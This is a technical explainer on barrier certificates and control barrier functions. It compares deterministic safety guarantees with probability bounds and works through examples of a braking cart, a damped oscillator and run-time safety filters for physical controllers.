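# Barrier certificates and safe controllers: deterministic guarantees compared with probability bounds

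## What does it mean to guarantee that a controlled system stays safe?

In control theory, a barrier certificate is a function of a system's state whose properties prove that the system never enters an unsafe region. Engineers use barrier certificates to check the controllers of vehicles, robots and other machines before use, and to correct the controllers' commands during operation. Such a certificate gives a deterministic guarantee, a proof that no run of the system becomes unsafe as long as the stated assumptions hold. The main alternative is to model the system as random and prove a lower bound on the probability that it stays safe for a given time.

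The notion of safety behind such guarantees comes from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977 for the correctness of programs (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). A safety property, the kind barrier certificates deal with, requires that bad things do not happen, whereas a liveness property requires that good things eventually do. A machine that never moves is safe but does nothing useful, so designers usually want both properties.

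### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose a cart rolls along a straight track towards a wall. The cart's *state* is the list of numbers needed to predict its motion, here the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The *input* u is the acceleration from the motor and brakes, which the hardware limits to between −2 and 2 m/s². The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes. Here, d decreases at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. A *controller* sets the input based on the current state, for instance by braking fully whenever d is below 5 m. The controller and the dynamics together form the *closed loop*, which has no free input. Anything else that affects the motion, such as a slope or a patch of oil, is a *disturbance*.

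The *safe set* contains the states that the cart may occupy, those with d ≥ 0, and the *unsafe set* contains the rest. A cart in the safe set may still be unable to avoid a crash. For example, a cart 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s is in the safe set, but no allowed input can prevent the crash, because a cart at speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 4 m here. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses the same braking-distance formula in a proof about a robot on a line, where the robot counts as safe only if it can brake to a complete stop at all times.

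So the useful set is smaller than the safe set. For a cart moving towards the wall, it consists of the states with d ≥ v²/4. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v. The margin d − v²/4 therefore stays constant until the cart stops, so a cart that starts in this set stays in it.

A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. If a forward invariant set lies inside the safe set, the system is safe for all time from any starting state in the forward invariant set. Forward invariance is a property of the closed loop, so changing the controller can destroy it. For example, the set d ≥ v²/4 is not forward invariant for a cart that never brakes. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes forward invariance from *controlled* invariance, which requires only that some controller could keep the state in the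 set.

Papers use different names for these sets. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the permitted states the constraint set and reserves "safe set" for an invariant set inside it. Ames and colleagues also use "safe set" for the set that the controller keeps invariant. The plainer usage, in which the safe set is just the set of permitted states, separates the position of the wall from the distance needed to brake before it.

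For the cart, school algebra gives the invariant set. Wang and colleagues study a car on a race track. The car has five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate), and a computer has to find the largest invariant set numerically on a grid. As with the cart, the set shrinks away from the edges of the track at higher speeds, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

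A disturbance shrinks the set further. Suppose oil on the track can reduce the braking to any value between 1.5 and 2 m/s². A designer who wants safety for every value in that range must assume 1.5 m/s², which changes the condition to d ≥ v²/3. At 4 m/s the cart then needs about 5.3 m to stop instead of 4 m.

### Continuous and discrete time

The cart moves in continuous time according to a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, w the disturbance and ẋ the rate at which the state changes. A digital controller reads its sensors and sets the input u at fixed intervals, so a discrete-time model may suit it, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where k counts the steps. In discrete time, a set is forward invariant if every step from a state in the set ends in the set.

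A discrete-time proof covers only the sampled instants, and Wang and colleagues warn that practical designs must also consider what happens between them. If the cart is 0.2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, with full reverse acceleration, the equations put it 0.2 m from the wall again one second later, now moving away. But halfway through that second it would have travelled 0.25 m forward, so it would have hit the wall. A model with one-second steps contains no unsafe state along this trajectory.

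### Why tests do not settle the matter

Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives the standard objection to checking a controller by running it many times: a continuous state can take infinitely many values, so simulation can never cover all behaviours and may miss bad ones. This hardly matters for a simple braking rule, because the algebra above covers every starting state. A neural network controller has thousands or millions of trained parameters and allows no such short calculation. Its output can also change sharply between two neighbouring states that nobody tested.

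*Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a system with a neural network controller by its initial states, admissible perturbations, time step, time horizon, and the unsafe states at each step. The system meets the specification only if every trajectory from every initial state avoids the unsafe states at every step up to the horizon.

Test runs that all finish without a crash put an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the share of starting states that lead to one. Suppose that share is r and the tester draws n starts independently. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − r)ⁿ, so if one start in a thousand is bad, 100 runs will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues give a general formula for turning test runs into a bound. When no run fails, it reduces to the rule that if (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ β, then with confidence 1 − β the share of bad starts is at most r. For 100 clean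 runs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million clean runs, and no finite number brings it to zero.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) includes 100 simulated runs of a neural network that imitates a slower, optimisation-based controller. No run violated a constraint. The original controller's guarantees carry over to the network only if their outputs differ by less than a certain limit, so that limit matters more than the number of violations. The observed differences stayed below it in all 100 runs, which is encouraging, but a proof must show that they stay below it at every state the system can reach.

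A controller can pass every test in a trial run even when its certificate is wrong. Wang and colleagues could check this for their race car because they had computed the correct set of safe states. One learned certificate had a false-safe rate of 0.22%, meaning that it marked as safe some states from which a crash was unavoidable, yet a controller relying on it completed all 100 trials without a collision. Another learned certificate had a false-safe rate of zero to two decimal places, but on average only 99.6% of its trials were collision-free.

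According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, tools that verify a neural network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop remains safe over time. Other tools cover the closed loop by pushing whole sets of states through the network and the physical system together, but only for a limited number of steps, because their approximation errors compound. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also puts the practical limit of such methods at networks of a few hundred neurons.

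### Three claims that sound alike

A *deterministic guarantee* is the claim that the state never enters the unsafe set, for every initial state in a given set and every disturbance in a given range. For the cart, the claim is that it never hits the wall if it starts with d ≥ v²/3 and the braking stays between 1.5 and 2 m/s², so a single crash under those conditions would refute it.

A *probability bound* is the claim that a random system stays safe for N steps with probability at least p. The number N is the *horizon*, and the claim means little without it. If the cart had an independent 0.1% chance of hitting the wall at each step, it would avoid the wall for 1,000 steps with probability 37%, and for 10,000 steps with probability below one in 20,000. A crash does not refute a probability bound, since p = 0.99 allows one run in a hundred to fail. Prajna accepts this weaker claim because a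 system with random disturbances usually counts as unsafe under worst-case analysis. For example, if the model sets no upper limit on the strength of the wind gusts that push the cart, a strong enough gust could always drive it into the wall.

*Confidence* applies to guarantees computed from data. An engineer who does not know how well the brakes work might measure them in randomly chosen stops and calculate an invariant set from the measurements. An unlucky sample of stops can make the calculated set wrong, so the engineer can claim only that the guarantee is true with confidence 1 − β over the draw of the data. That guarantee may be deterministic or a probability bound.

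β bounds the probability that the collected data lead to a false guarantee, not how often carts crash. Suppose a thousand workshops each collect their own data and compute a deterministic guarantee with β = 0.01. On average, at most about ten of them will hold a false guarantee. In the other workshops, no cart ever crashes while the assumptions hold. In the workshops with a false guarantee, carts might crash often, rarely or never, and β gives no information about which.

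Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, distinguish these two uses of probability, one for the randomness in a system's evolution and one for the random sampling of data. They point out that some methods nest one probability inside another. For example, the scenario approach, which solves an optimisation problem on random samples, gives a claim of the form "with confidence 1 − β, the condition fails on at most a share r of the states". For safety-critical uses, they consider r more troubling than β because it allows rare and possibly critical violations.

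Raising the confidence also takes far fewer extra runs than lowering r. In the formula for clean test runs, going from 95% confidence to a β of one in ten billion takes fewer than eight times as many runs, while cutting r by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many. Papers can therefore report very high confidence in a modest bound. Wang and colleagues checked learned certificates for a more realistic race car with a million simulated runs of two seconds each. They report a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that at most 1% of the certified states are unsafe, so a reader who noticed only the confidence would think the car much safer than the result shows.

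### Randomness and ignorance

In those race-car simulations, the car is deterministic, so each starting state either always leads to a crash or never does. The probability comes only from the testers' random choice of starting states. The 1% no longer applies if users start the car from different places or someone deliberately seeks out the bad starts.

Suppose the cart's braking strength lies somewhere between 1 and 3 m/s². It may vary randomly because the surface is patchy, taking a new value in that range every tenth of a second. Over a stop from 4 m/s, these variations largely cancel, and the cart nearly always needs about 4 m. Alternatively, the brakes may have one fixed strength that nobody has measured. If that strength is 1 m/s², the cart needs 8 m every time. A designer who models an unknown fixed strength as random variation will calculate a reassuring probability of safety, even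 though the cart may fail on every run.

Real problems involve both random variation and fixed conditions. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats initial speed, vehicle parameters and road conditions as random and simulates emergency braking to obtain a distribution of stopping distances. This seems sensible for a fleet of cars on many roads. But if one car has worn brakes, the wear is fixed, so the fleet's distribution is a poor predictor of that car's next stopping distance.

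### Verifying a controller and synthesising one

Samari and colleagues distinguish verification from synthesis. *Verification* means determining whether the closed loop with a given controller meets the specification or, for a random system, the probability that it does. *Synthesis* means designing a controller that enforces the specification or maximizes the probability of meeting it.

Verification requires the given controller's input to keep the system in the set from every state in it, while synthesis requires only that some allowed input do so at each state. For example, a controller that never brakes harder than 1 m/s² needs 8 m to stop a cart from 4 m/s. Verification will therefore reject it at a distance of 6 m, although a controller that brakes harder could still stop the cart with 2 m to spare.

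The two tasks can also be combined. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE that starts from a proven envelope, a description of which inputs are acceptable in which states, and derives from it a specification for the neural network. Any network that meets this specification inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time. The hard reasoning about motion therefore happens only once, and the network can then be checked on its own. The method's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

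### Every guarantee concerns a model

All these claims are theorems about equations. The cart's proof assumes that full braking begins the instant the controller commands it. In the emergency-braking simulations, the braking force instead builds up with a time constant of 150 milliseconds, which is typical of production hydraulic brakes. With that delay, a cart moving at 4 m/s needs about 4.6 m to stop, so a real cart that starts 4 m from the wall would hit it even though the proof contains no error. The remedy is to add the missing variable, the actual braking force, to the model's state, as the emergency-braking study does.

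Ames and colleagues attach the same caveat to their own central theorem. Formally, the system never leaves the set, but noise and modelling errors might still force it out. Samari and colleagues go further, arguing that accurate models are often unavailable in practice and that existing ones tend to be either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use.

Even with a good model, a safety guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment. The 2014 proof about the robot on a line assumes that the robot starts at a safe distance and that the obstacle never exceeds a known top speed. It shows that the robot will not "actively collide" with the obstacle, which presumably means the obstacle could still run into a robot that has already stopped.

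Probability bounds also depend on conditions, which can be harder to check. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error bounds from past runs, assumes that old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* notes that data from systems under feedback control often violate this assumption, because the controller's actions influence which states come next.

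## What does a barrier certificate prove?

The cart's stopping-distance argument works because the margin d − v²/4 never shrinks under full braking. Barrier certificates generalize this argument. To prove that no trajectory becomes unsafe, the designer finds a function B of the state that satisfies three inequalities, and doesn't need to solve the equations of motion. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) set out the method for safety. Prajna had earlier used such functions to test models against data.

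### Three conditions and a short proof

Take a system ẋ = f(x, w) whose state x lies in a region X and whose disturbance w lies in a known range. A differentiable function B is a barrier certificate if

1. B ≤ 0 at every initial state,
2. B > 0 at every unsafe state, and
3. dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state in X, for every disturbance in the range.

By the chain rule, we get dB/dt by multiplying the slope of B in each state variable by that variable's rate of change, then adding the results. It depends only on the current state and disturbance, so we can calculate it without knowing the trajectory.

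The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts at an initial state and reaches an unsafe state at time T. B is at most 0 at the start and never rises, so it is still at most 0 at time T. But B is above 0 at every unsafe state, so no such trajectory exists. Since T can be any time, the guarantee has no time limit.

For the cart, B = v²/4 − d satisfies all three conditions. It is the margin with its sign reversed, so dB/dt = 0 while the cart moves toward the wall under full braking. On the oily track, when the cart decelerates at b, v²/3 − d changes at the rate v(1 − 2b/3). This rate is zero or negative because b is at least 1.5 m/s².

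The proof covers only trajectories that stay in X. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) includes this restriction in its definition of safety. If X is a box around the working area, the designer must also show that the state cannot leave the box, for example by treating the states near its edge as unsafe.

Condition 3 lets the disturbance change arbitrarily fast. If the unknown is instead a fixed parameter p, like the strength of worn brakes, B may also depend on p, which makes a certificate easier to find. Prajna and Jadbabaie did this for a spring-like system with p anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The initial states included a point where the system balances, and a trajectory that starts close to such a point can stay near it arbitrarily long. A calculation over a fixed time span therefore could not have verified safety exactly, but a polynomial B of degree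 four did. For hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of dynamics, they used one function for each mode and required that no switch take B from 0 or below to above 0.

In discrete time, the third condition becomes B(f(x)) ≤ B(x), as in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023). B is at most 0 at the start and never increases from one step to the next, so by induction it stays at most 0. For random systems, a similar condition limits the expected value of B and yields a probability bound.

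### A damped oscillator

A weight on a spring with friction gives a complete example. Let x₁ be its position and x₂ its velocity, in units that make the equations

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂.

The initial states are those within distance 1 of the origin, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 1.5. The candidate is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. It is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 1.25 on the unsafe ones. Its derivative is

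dB/dt = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂²,

which is never positive. All three conditions hold, so the weight never reaches 1.5. Physically, x₁² + x₂² is twice the energy of the weight and spring, and friction can only remove energy. The proof also gives more than the problem required, since the state never leaves the unit disc and the same B would work for an unsafe region starting anywhere beyond x₁ = 1.

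A certificate proves safety only for the dynamics it was checked against, though. Suppose an engineer approximates the oscillator in time steps of 0.1, adding 0.1 times the current rate of change at each step. The state (1, 0) then moves to (1, −0.1) and B rises to 0.01, so B is not a certificate for the stepped model.

### Lyapunov functions and Nagumo's condition

Barrier certificates resemble Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving that a system settles at a rest point. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory that starts away from the rest point. For the oscillator, V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is a Lyapunov function, with dV/dt = −V. Both methods check a condition on a derivative instead of solving the equations.

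A Lyapunov function V also gives a barrier certificate whenever some level c separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, because V cannot rise above c after starting below it. Here V is at most 1.5 on the initial states and at least 1.6875 on the unsafe ones, so V − 1.6 is a second certificate for the oscillator. It also works for the stepped model, where each step multiplies V by 0.91. However, a certificate of the form V − c works only if the unsafe region starts beyond x₁ = √2, or about 1.41, whereas the energy-based B works for any unsafe region that starts beyond x₁ = 1.

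A system with a barrier certificate need not settle anywhere. For example, if ẋ = −1, the initial states are x ≤ 0 and the unsafe states are x ≥ 1, then B = x is a certificate, but x decreases without bound.

The geometric idea behind barrier certificates predates the name. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo asked when a set keeps every solution that starts in it, a property called forward invariance. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In today's terms, his condition is that the velocity at each boundary point of a closed set must not point out of the set. Interior states need no condition because a trajectory must cross the boundary to leave.

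This condition guarantees only that at least one solution from each starting state stays in the set, at least for a while. For example, ẋ = √|x| with the set x ≤ 0 satisfies the condition, because the velocity at 0 is zero and so does not point outwards. One solution starting at 0 stays there for all time, but another, x = t²/4, leaves the set at once. Nagumo ruled out such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the velocity can change with distance from the set and so ensures that every solution starting in the set stays there.

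Another of Nagumo's theorems, from 62 years before Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper, comes very close to a barrier certificate. He showed that a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, near each of its points, there is a function that is zero on the set, positive outside it, and never increases along solutions. Unlike barrier certificates, these functions may depend on time, need not be differentiable, and exist only near each point.

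### A trap at the boundary

Requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 only where B = 0 is not enough to prove safety, even though Nagumo's condition also concerns only the boundary. The main theorem for continuous systems in Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper uses this requirement, which would let more functions qualify as certificates, and the theorem is false as stated.

Suppose a state follows ẋ = 1, so it moves to the right at constant speed. If it starts at −1 and the unsafe states are x ≥ 1, the function B = x³ satisfies all three conditions of the theorem. B is −1 at the initial state and at least 1 on the unsafe states, and its time derivative, 3x², is 0 at the only point where B = 0. Yet the state reaches the unsafe point x = 1 after two seconds.

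Nagumo's condition correctly fails here, because the velocity at 0 points out of the set x ≤ 0. The function x³ conceals this, since its slope at 0 is zero and dB/dt would therefore be 0 there whatever the velocity. There are several ways to repair the theorem:

- Require the slope of B to be nonzero wherever B = 0, for dynamics that satisfy a Lipschitz condition.
- Require dB/dt < 0, strictly, wherever B = 0. Nagumo proved a theorem of this kind, and Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, uses the same condition with the sign of B reversed.
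- Require dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere, as in condition 3 above. The 2004 paper includes this version too, as a more restrictive alternative.

A function that satisfies one repaired condition can fail another. The energy-based B for the oscillator fails the strict test at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the weight is momentarily still and friction removes no energy. The second certificate, V − 1.6, passes because its derivative is −1.6 everywhere on its zero level.

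### Weaker conditions

Requiring that B never rises anywhere keeps the proof valid, but is often stricter than necessary. Suppose a car approaches a stop line, and its speed in metres per second always equals its remaining distance d in metres. The car slows as it gets closer and never crosses the line. But the natural candidate B = −d fails condition 3 because it rises the whole time, from −10 towards 0 if the car starts 10 m away.

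Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, replaced condition 3 with

dB/dt ≤ λB at every state in X,

where λ is a fixed number. To see why this is enough, multiply B by e^(−λt). The product never rises along a trajectory, so B at time t is at most e^(λt) times its starting value, which is at most 0. The car satisfies the condition with λ = −1. In general, a negative λ permits B to rise towards 0, but ever more slowly as it gets close. The function x³ fails for every λ, because just to the right of 0 its derivative 3x² is larger than λx³.

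Kong and colleagues describe the exponential condition with negative λ as less conservative than the non-increasing one. This is true where B is negative, but where B is positive, λB is negative and the exponential condition is stricter because B must fall at a minimum rate. The energy-based B for the oscillator fails the exponential condition for every negative λ because its derivative at (1.2, 0) is 0, while λB is below 0. The function V − 1.6 passes with λ = −1. Neither condition includes the other, so it makes sense to try several values of λ.

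The number λ can be replaced by a continuous function m(x) of the state, with nearly the same proof. Prajna and Jadbabaie used this form in their computations, with a polynomial for m, so the flaw in their theorem does not affect the certificates they computed that way. For the function x³ and the system ẋ = 1, m would have to be at least 3/x just to the right of 0, so it could not be continuous at 0.

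The extra freedom seems to have helped a lot in one of their examples, a system with three continuous variables and a controller that switches on and off. Their first certificate, with m = 0, covered disturbances up to 0.005. After two more searches, first for m and then for a new B, the proof covered disturbances up to 1. This comparison overstates the gain somewhat, because their procedure deliberately starts with a small range of disturbances, and m = 0 might have covered a larger one.

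In discrete time, a *k-inductive* certificate lets B rise for a few steps as long as it comes back down. Samari and colleagues trace the idea to software verification. The certificate uses a whole number k, a limit ε on the rise in a single step, and a level d greater than kε. (This ε is unrelated to model error.) B must be at most 0 on initial states and at least d on unsafe states. It must rise by at most ε in any one step, and it must never be higher after k steps than it was at the start of them. B is therefore at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. Between those steps it can rise at most k − 1 times, so it stays below d. With k = 1, B can never rise, and the certificate is an ordinary one.

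For example, suppose a heater alternately warms a room by 1 °C in one minute and lets it cool by 1 °C in the next. The room starts at 20 °C or below, and 23 °C or more is unsafe. B = T − 20, where T is the temperature, rises every other minute, so it is not an ordinary certificate. But it never rises by more than 1 in a minute and has no net rise over any two minutes, so it is 2-inductive with ε = 1 and d = 3. An ordinary certificate also exists, equal to T − 20 when the heater is about to run and T − 21 when the room is about to cool. With k-induction, the designer doesn't need to find this less obvious function, but the check involves k steps of the dynamics at once, and for polynomial dynamics the degree multiplies with every step. *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the idea from a single function to a set of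 functions.

### Must a safe system have a certificate?

A certificate implies safety. The *converse* question is whether safety implies that a certificate exists.

In discrete time, every safe system has a barrier certificate, and Murali and colleagues give a short proof. Let B be 0 on every state that the system can reach from its initial states, and 1 everywhere else. The initial states are reachable, so B is 0 there. Because the system is safe, no unsafe state is reachable, so B is 1 on every unsafe state. Every step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, so B never rises. The proof is little help in practice, because anyone who could write down the set of reachable states would already know whether the system is safe.

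That function jumps from 0 to 1, so it cannot be used in continuous time, where B has to be differentiable. Take ẋ = x², with initial state −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1. The solution is x = −1/(1 + t), which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the system is safe. But the velocity is positive everywhere except at 0. If B never increases along trajectories, it cannot increase with x, so B(1) ≤ B(−1) ≤ 0. This contradicts condition 2, so no certificate exists.

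Whether a safe system has a barrier certificate depends on which condition the certificate must meet. With the multiplier m(x) = x, the function B = x proves the system ẋ = x² safe, since dB/dt = x² = m(x)B. Under the strict condition, even a system that never moves can lack a certificate. If ẋ = 0, with the same initial and unsafe states, B must pass through zero somewhere between −1 and 1, where dB/dt is 0 instead of negative as the condition requires. Ratschan credits Taly and Tiwari's *Deductive Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) with showing that a safe system need not have a strict certificate.

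The system ẋ = x² is only just safe. If the true dynamics were ẋ = x² + 0.0001, the state would pass 0 and reach 1 after about 312 seconds. Ratschan calls a system *robustly safe* if it remains safe whenever the velocity differs from the model by up to some fixed positive amount. He proves that every robustly safe system with smooth dynamics has a certificate, even under the strict condition, if the safe set is bounded and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch. To prove this, he takes the set of states that the system can reach under such errors, measures how long a trajectory takes to get to the boundary of that set, and smooths the result into a differentiable function. An earlier theorem by Wisniewski and Sloth also used robustness but covered only a special class of dynamics.

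Prajna and Rantzer had proved the first converse theorem with a different method. They illustrate it with a system of four states, where state 1 is initial, state 4 is unsafe, and the possible moves are 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 2 to 4. A certificate assigns a number to each state so that no move raises the number and state 4 has a higher number than state 1. No certificate exists here because the moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 lead from the initial state to the unsafe one, and the number cannot rise along the way. Every finite system of this kind has either a certificate or an unsafe path, which follows from the duality theory of linear programming.

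Their theorem extends this to continuous time if some function strictly decreases along the motion at every state in X. This excludes any region with a rest point, because the state does not move there and the function cannot decrease. They can sometimes cut out a small neighbourhood of the rest point, but only if it contains no initial or unsafe states. The oscillator has a rest point at the origin, which is one of its initial states, so their theorem does not apply even though the oscillator has a simple certificate.

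For engineering, Ratschan's result is the more reassuring of the two, because a careful designer would already reject a system that an arbitrarily small error could make unsafe. But his theorem does not limit how complicated the certificate may be, and computer searches usually consider only functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials up to a certain degree.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

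No linear function is a barrier certificate for the oscillator. The derivative of a linear function B along the motion is itself linear and zero at the origin, so it is positive somewhere unless B is constant, and a constant cannot separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. The lack of a linear certificate does not mean that the oscillator is unsafe, since a polynomial of degree two proves that it is safe.

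*Closure Certificates* (2023) proves that, however high the degree, there is a safe system that no polynomial barrier certificate of that degree can prove safe. It also shows that a linear closure certificate, which is a function of pairs of states instead of single states, can prove those systems safe, though searching for one takes more computation.

A search can therefore fail for several reasons. The system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no certificate of the chosen kind, as with ẋ = x². A certificate may also exist outside the family of functions that the program searched, or the program may have missed one inside it. Samari and colleagues warn that a failed search supports no conclusion about safety. Showing that a system is unsafe requires a trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one.

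## How does a barrier certificate keep a running controller safe?

The certificates described so far apply to a closed loop, where the controller has already fixed the input. If the input has not yet been chosen, the same inequality determines which inputs are safe at each moment, and a program can replace any unsafe input the controller picks with a safe one. The controller may be a human driver or a neural network, because the proof does not depend on how it chooses inputs.

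### From B to h

A *control barrier certificate* is a barrier certificate for a system with inputs. At each state, at least one allowed input must satisfy the condition on dB/dt. Wieland and Allgöwer proposed the first version in 2007 under the name "control barrier function". Work on run-time control usually uses h = −B instead, and h is now called the *control barrier function*. It is at least 0 exactly on the set that the controller must keep invariant, so its value acts as a safety margin. Ames and colleagues summarise the 2007 condition, in terms of h, as dh/dt ≥ 0 for some allowed input.

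Like the original condition on B, this is stricter than necessary. The cart's margin stays constant only under full braking, so a cart moving towards a wall 100 m away would have to brake fully immediately.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a weaker condition, which in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive number. This is the exponential condition of Kong and colleagues with λ = −a and the sign of B reversed, so h may fall quickly where it is large but only slowly near zero. By the same proof as before, h at time t is at least e^(−at) times its starting value. With a = 0.5 and a starting value of 1.5, for example, h is still at least 0.55 after two seconds, and it never reaches zero.

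The general definition replaces a·h with α(h), where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing the set, some allowed input gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h). Any controller that always picks such inputs keeps the set forward invariant if it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes at a limited rate as the state changes. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues adds a condition missing from the 2016 paper, that the slope of h must not be zero on the set's boundary. This rules out functions like x³, for which the theorem in Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper fails.

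The weaker condition also helps when a disturbance pushes the state out of the set. There, h is negative and −a·h is positive, so the condition forces h to rise back towards zero, provided the allowed inputs are strong enough to satisfy it outside the set too. The condition also doesn't rule out any closed and bounded set that some controller can keep invariant, because h satisfies it on any such set for some α. This can fail for unbounded sets, because dh/dt may be arbitrarily negative at states that share the same value of h.

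An earlier form used functions such as 1/h, which grow without limit as the state approaches the boundary of the safe set. Very large values are hard for an embedded computer to handle, and such functions are not defined outside the set, so most later work uses h itself.

### The safety filter

In many machines the input enters the dynamics linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate of change of h is then F + G·u, where F is the rate with zero input and G is the effect of each unit of input. Both are known numbers once the state is known, so the condition on h becomes a linear inequality in u. A *safety filter* uses this inequality in a loop:

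1. Measure the state and read the input u₀ that the main controller proposes.
2. Calculate h, F and G at that state.
3. Find the allowed input u closest to u₀ that satisfies F + G·u ≥ −a·h.
4. Apply u until the next measurement, then repeat.

The third step minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints, so it is a *quadratic program*. Without input limits, it has an explicit solution. If u₀ already satisfies the inequality, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter adds G multiplied by (−a·h − F − G·u₀)/|G|², which is just enough to make the two sides of the inequality equal. According to Ames, Xu and colleagues, walking robots and scale-model cars have run related quadratic programs between 200 and 1,000 times a second.

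The same program can also include a goal. In one simulation, a car has a target speed of 22 m/s but must stay at least 1.8 seconds' travel behind the car in front. The distance is a hard constraint, while the speed is a soft one that the program may violate for a penalty. The car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car moving at 10 m/s. It reaches its target speed when the two constraints do not conflict, and otherwise settles at the speed of the car in front. However, it accelerates and brakes harder than is comfortable, because this first version does not limit the wheel force.

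A filter guarantees that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. A robot heading for a goal behind a long wall may stop at the point on the wall nearest the goal, even if there is a way round. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns such stopping points, which the system returns to after a small push.

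### The cart with a filter

Let p be the cart's distance from the wall and v its velocity, negative when it moves towards the wall. This time the input is limited to |u| ≤ 1 m/s². The dynamics are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and an approaching cart needs v²/2 metres to stop. The control barrier function is therefore

h = p − min(v, 0)²/2,

where min(v, 0) equals v when the cart approaches and 0 when it stands still or moves away.

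This h follows from a general recipe in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre and sets h to the lowest value the safety margin would reach during it. For the cart, the manoeuvre is full braking and the lowest value of p is h. The lane-keeping controller in the 2016 paper uses a function of the same form. Its value is the sideways distance left before the car's centre is 0.9 m from the middle of the lane, minus the distance needed to stop the sideways motion.

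When v is negative, dh/dt = v − v·u = −|v|(1 − u). Substituting this into dh/dt ≥ −a·h gives

u ≥ 1 − a·h/|v|.

Full braking, u = 1, satisfies this inequality at every state with h ≥ 0, so the filter always has an allowed input. When the cart stands still or moves away, dh/dt is at least 0 and the filter does not restrict u.

Suppose a = 0.5 and the cart moves towards the wall at 1 m/s. The filter allows full acceleration towards the wall from 4.5 m or farther, and coasting from 2.5 m or farther. At p = 2, h is 1.5 and the filter requires u ≥ 0.25. At p = 0.5, h is 0 and the filter allows only full braking. A driver who coasts never reaches p = 0.5 at 1 m/s, because the filter starts to slow the cart at 2.5 m. From then on the cart keeps slowing as it approaches, and near the wall its speed in m/s is about half the remaining distance in metres.

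The number a determines how early the filter acts. At p = 2 and v = −1, the filter requires u ≥ 0.625 if a = 0.25, but still permits some acceleration towards the wall if a = 1. Any positive a is safe here, because full braking keeps h constant.

The cart lacks the recovery property outside the set, though. At p = 0.4 and v = −1, h is −0.1 and the filter would need u ≥ 1.05, more than the brakes can deliver.

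The cart example also shows why the theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller. Suppose the cart starts at p = 0.5 and v = −1, exactly its stopping distance from the wall. The filter brakes fully and the cart comes to rest touching the wall. At v = 0, the input no longer affects dh/dt, so the filter accepts any u. If the driver is still accelerating towards the wall, the filter's output jumps from full braking to full acceleration and the cart pushes into the wall. A small initial margin removes the problem, because a cart that starts with h above 0 never reaches this state.

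*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the output of such a quadratic program is Lipschitz continuous. The other 2016 paper proves this for its own program, but only when the input has no limits and affects the barrier function everywhere inside the set.

### Why distance alone is not enough

The distance to the wall, h = p, does not work as a control barrier function here because its rate of change is v, which does not contain u. Whether the condition v ≥ −a·p holds at a given instant therefore does not depend on the controller's input at that instant. With a = 0.5, a cart 2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s just satisfies the condition. If the cart has not slowed down a moment later, the condition is false and no input can make it true at that instant.

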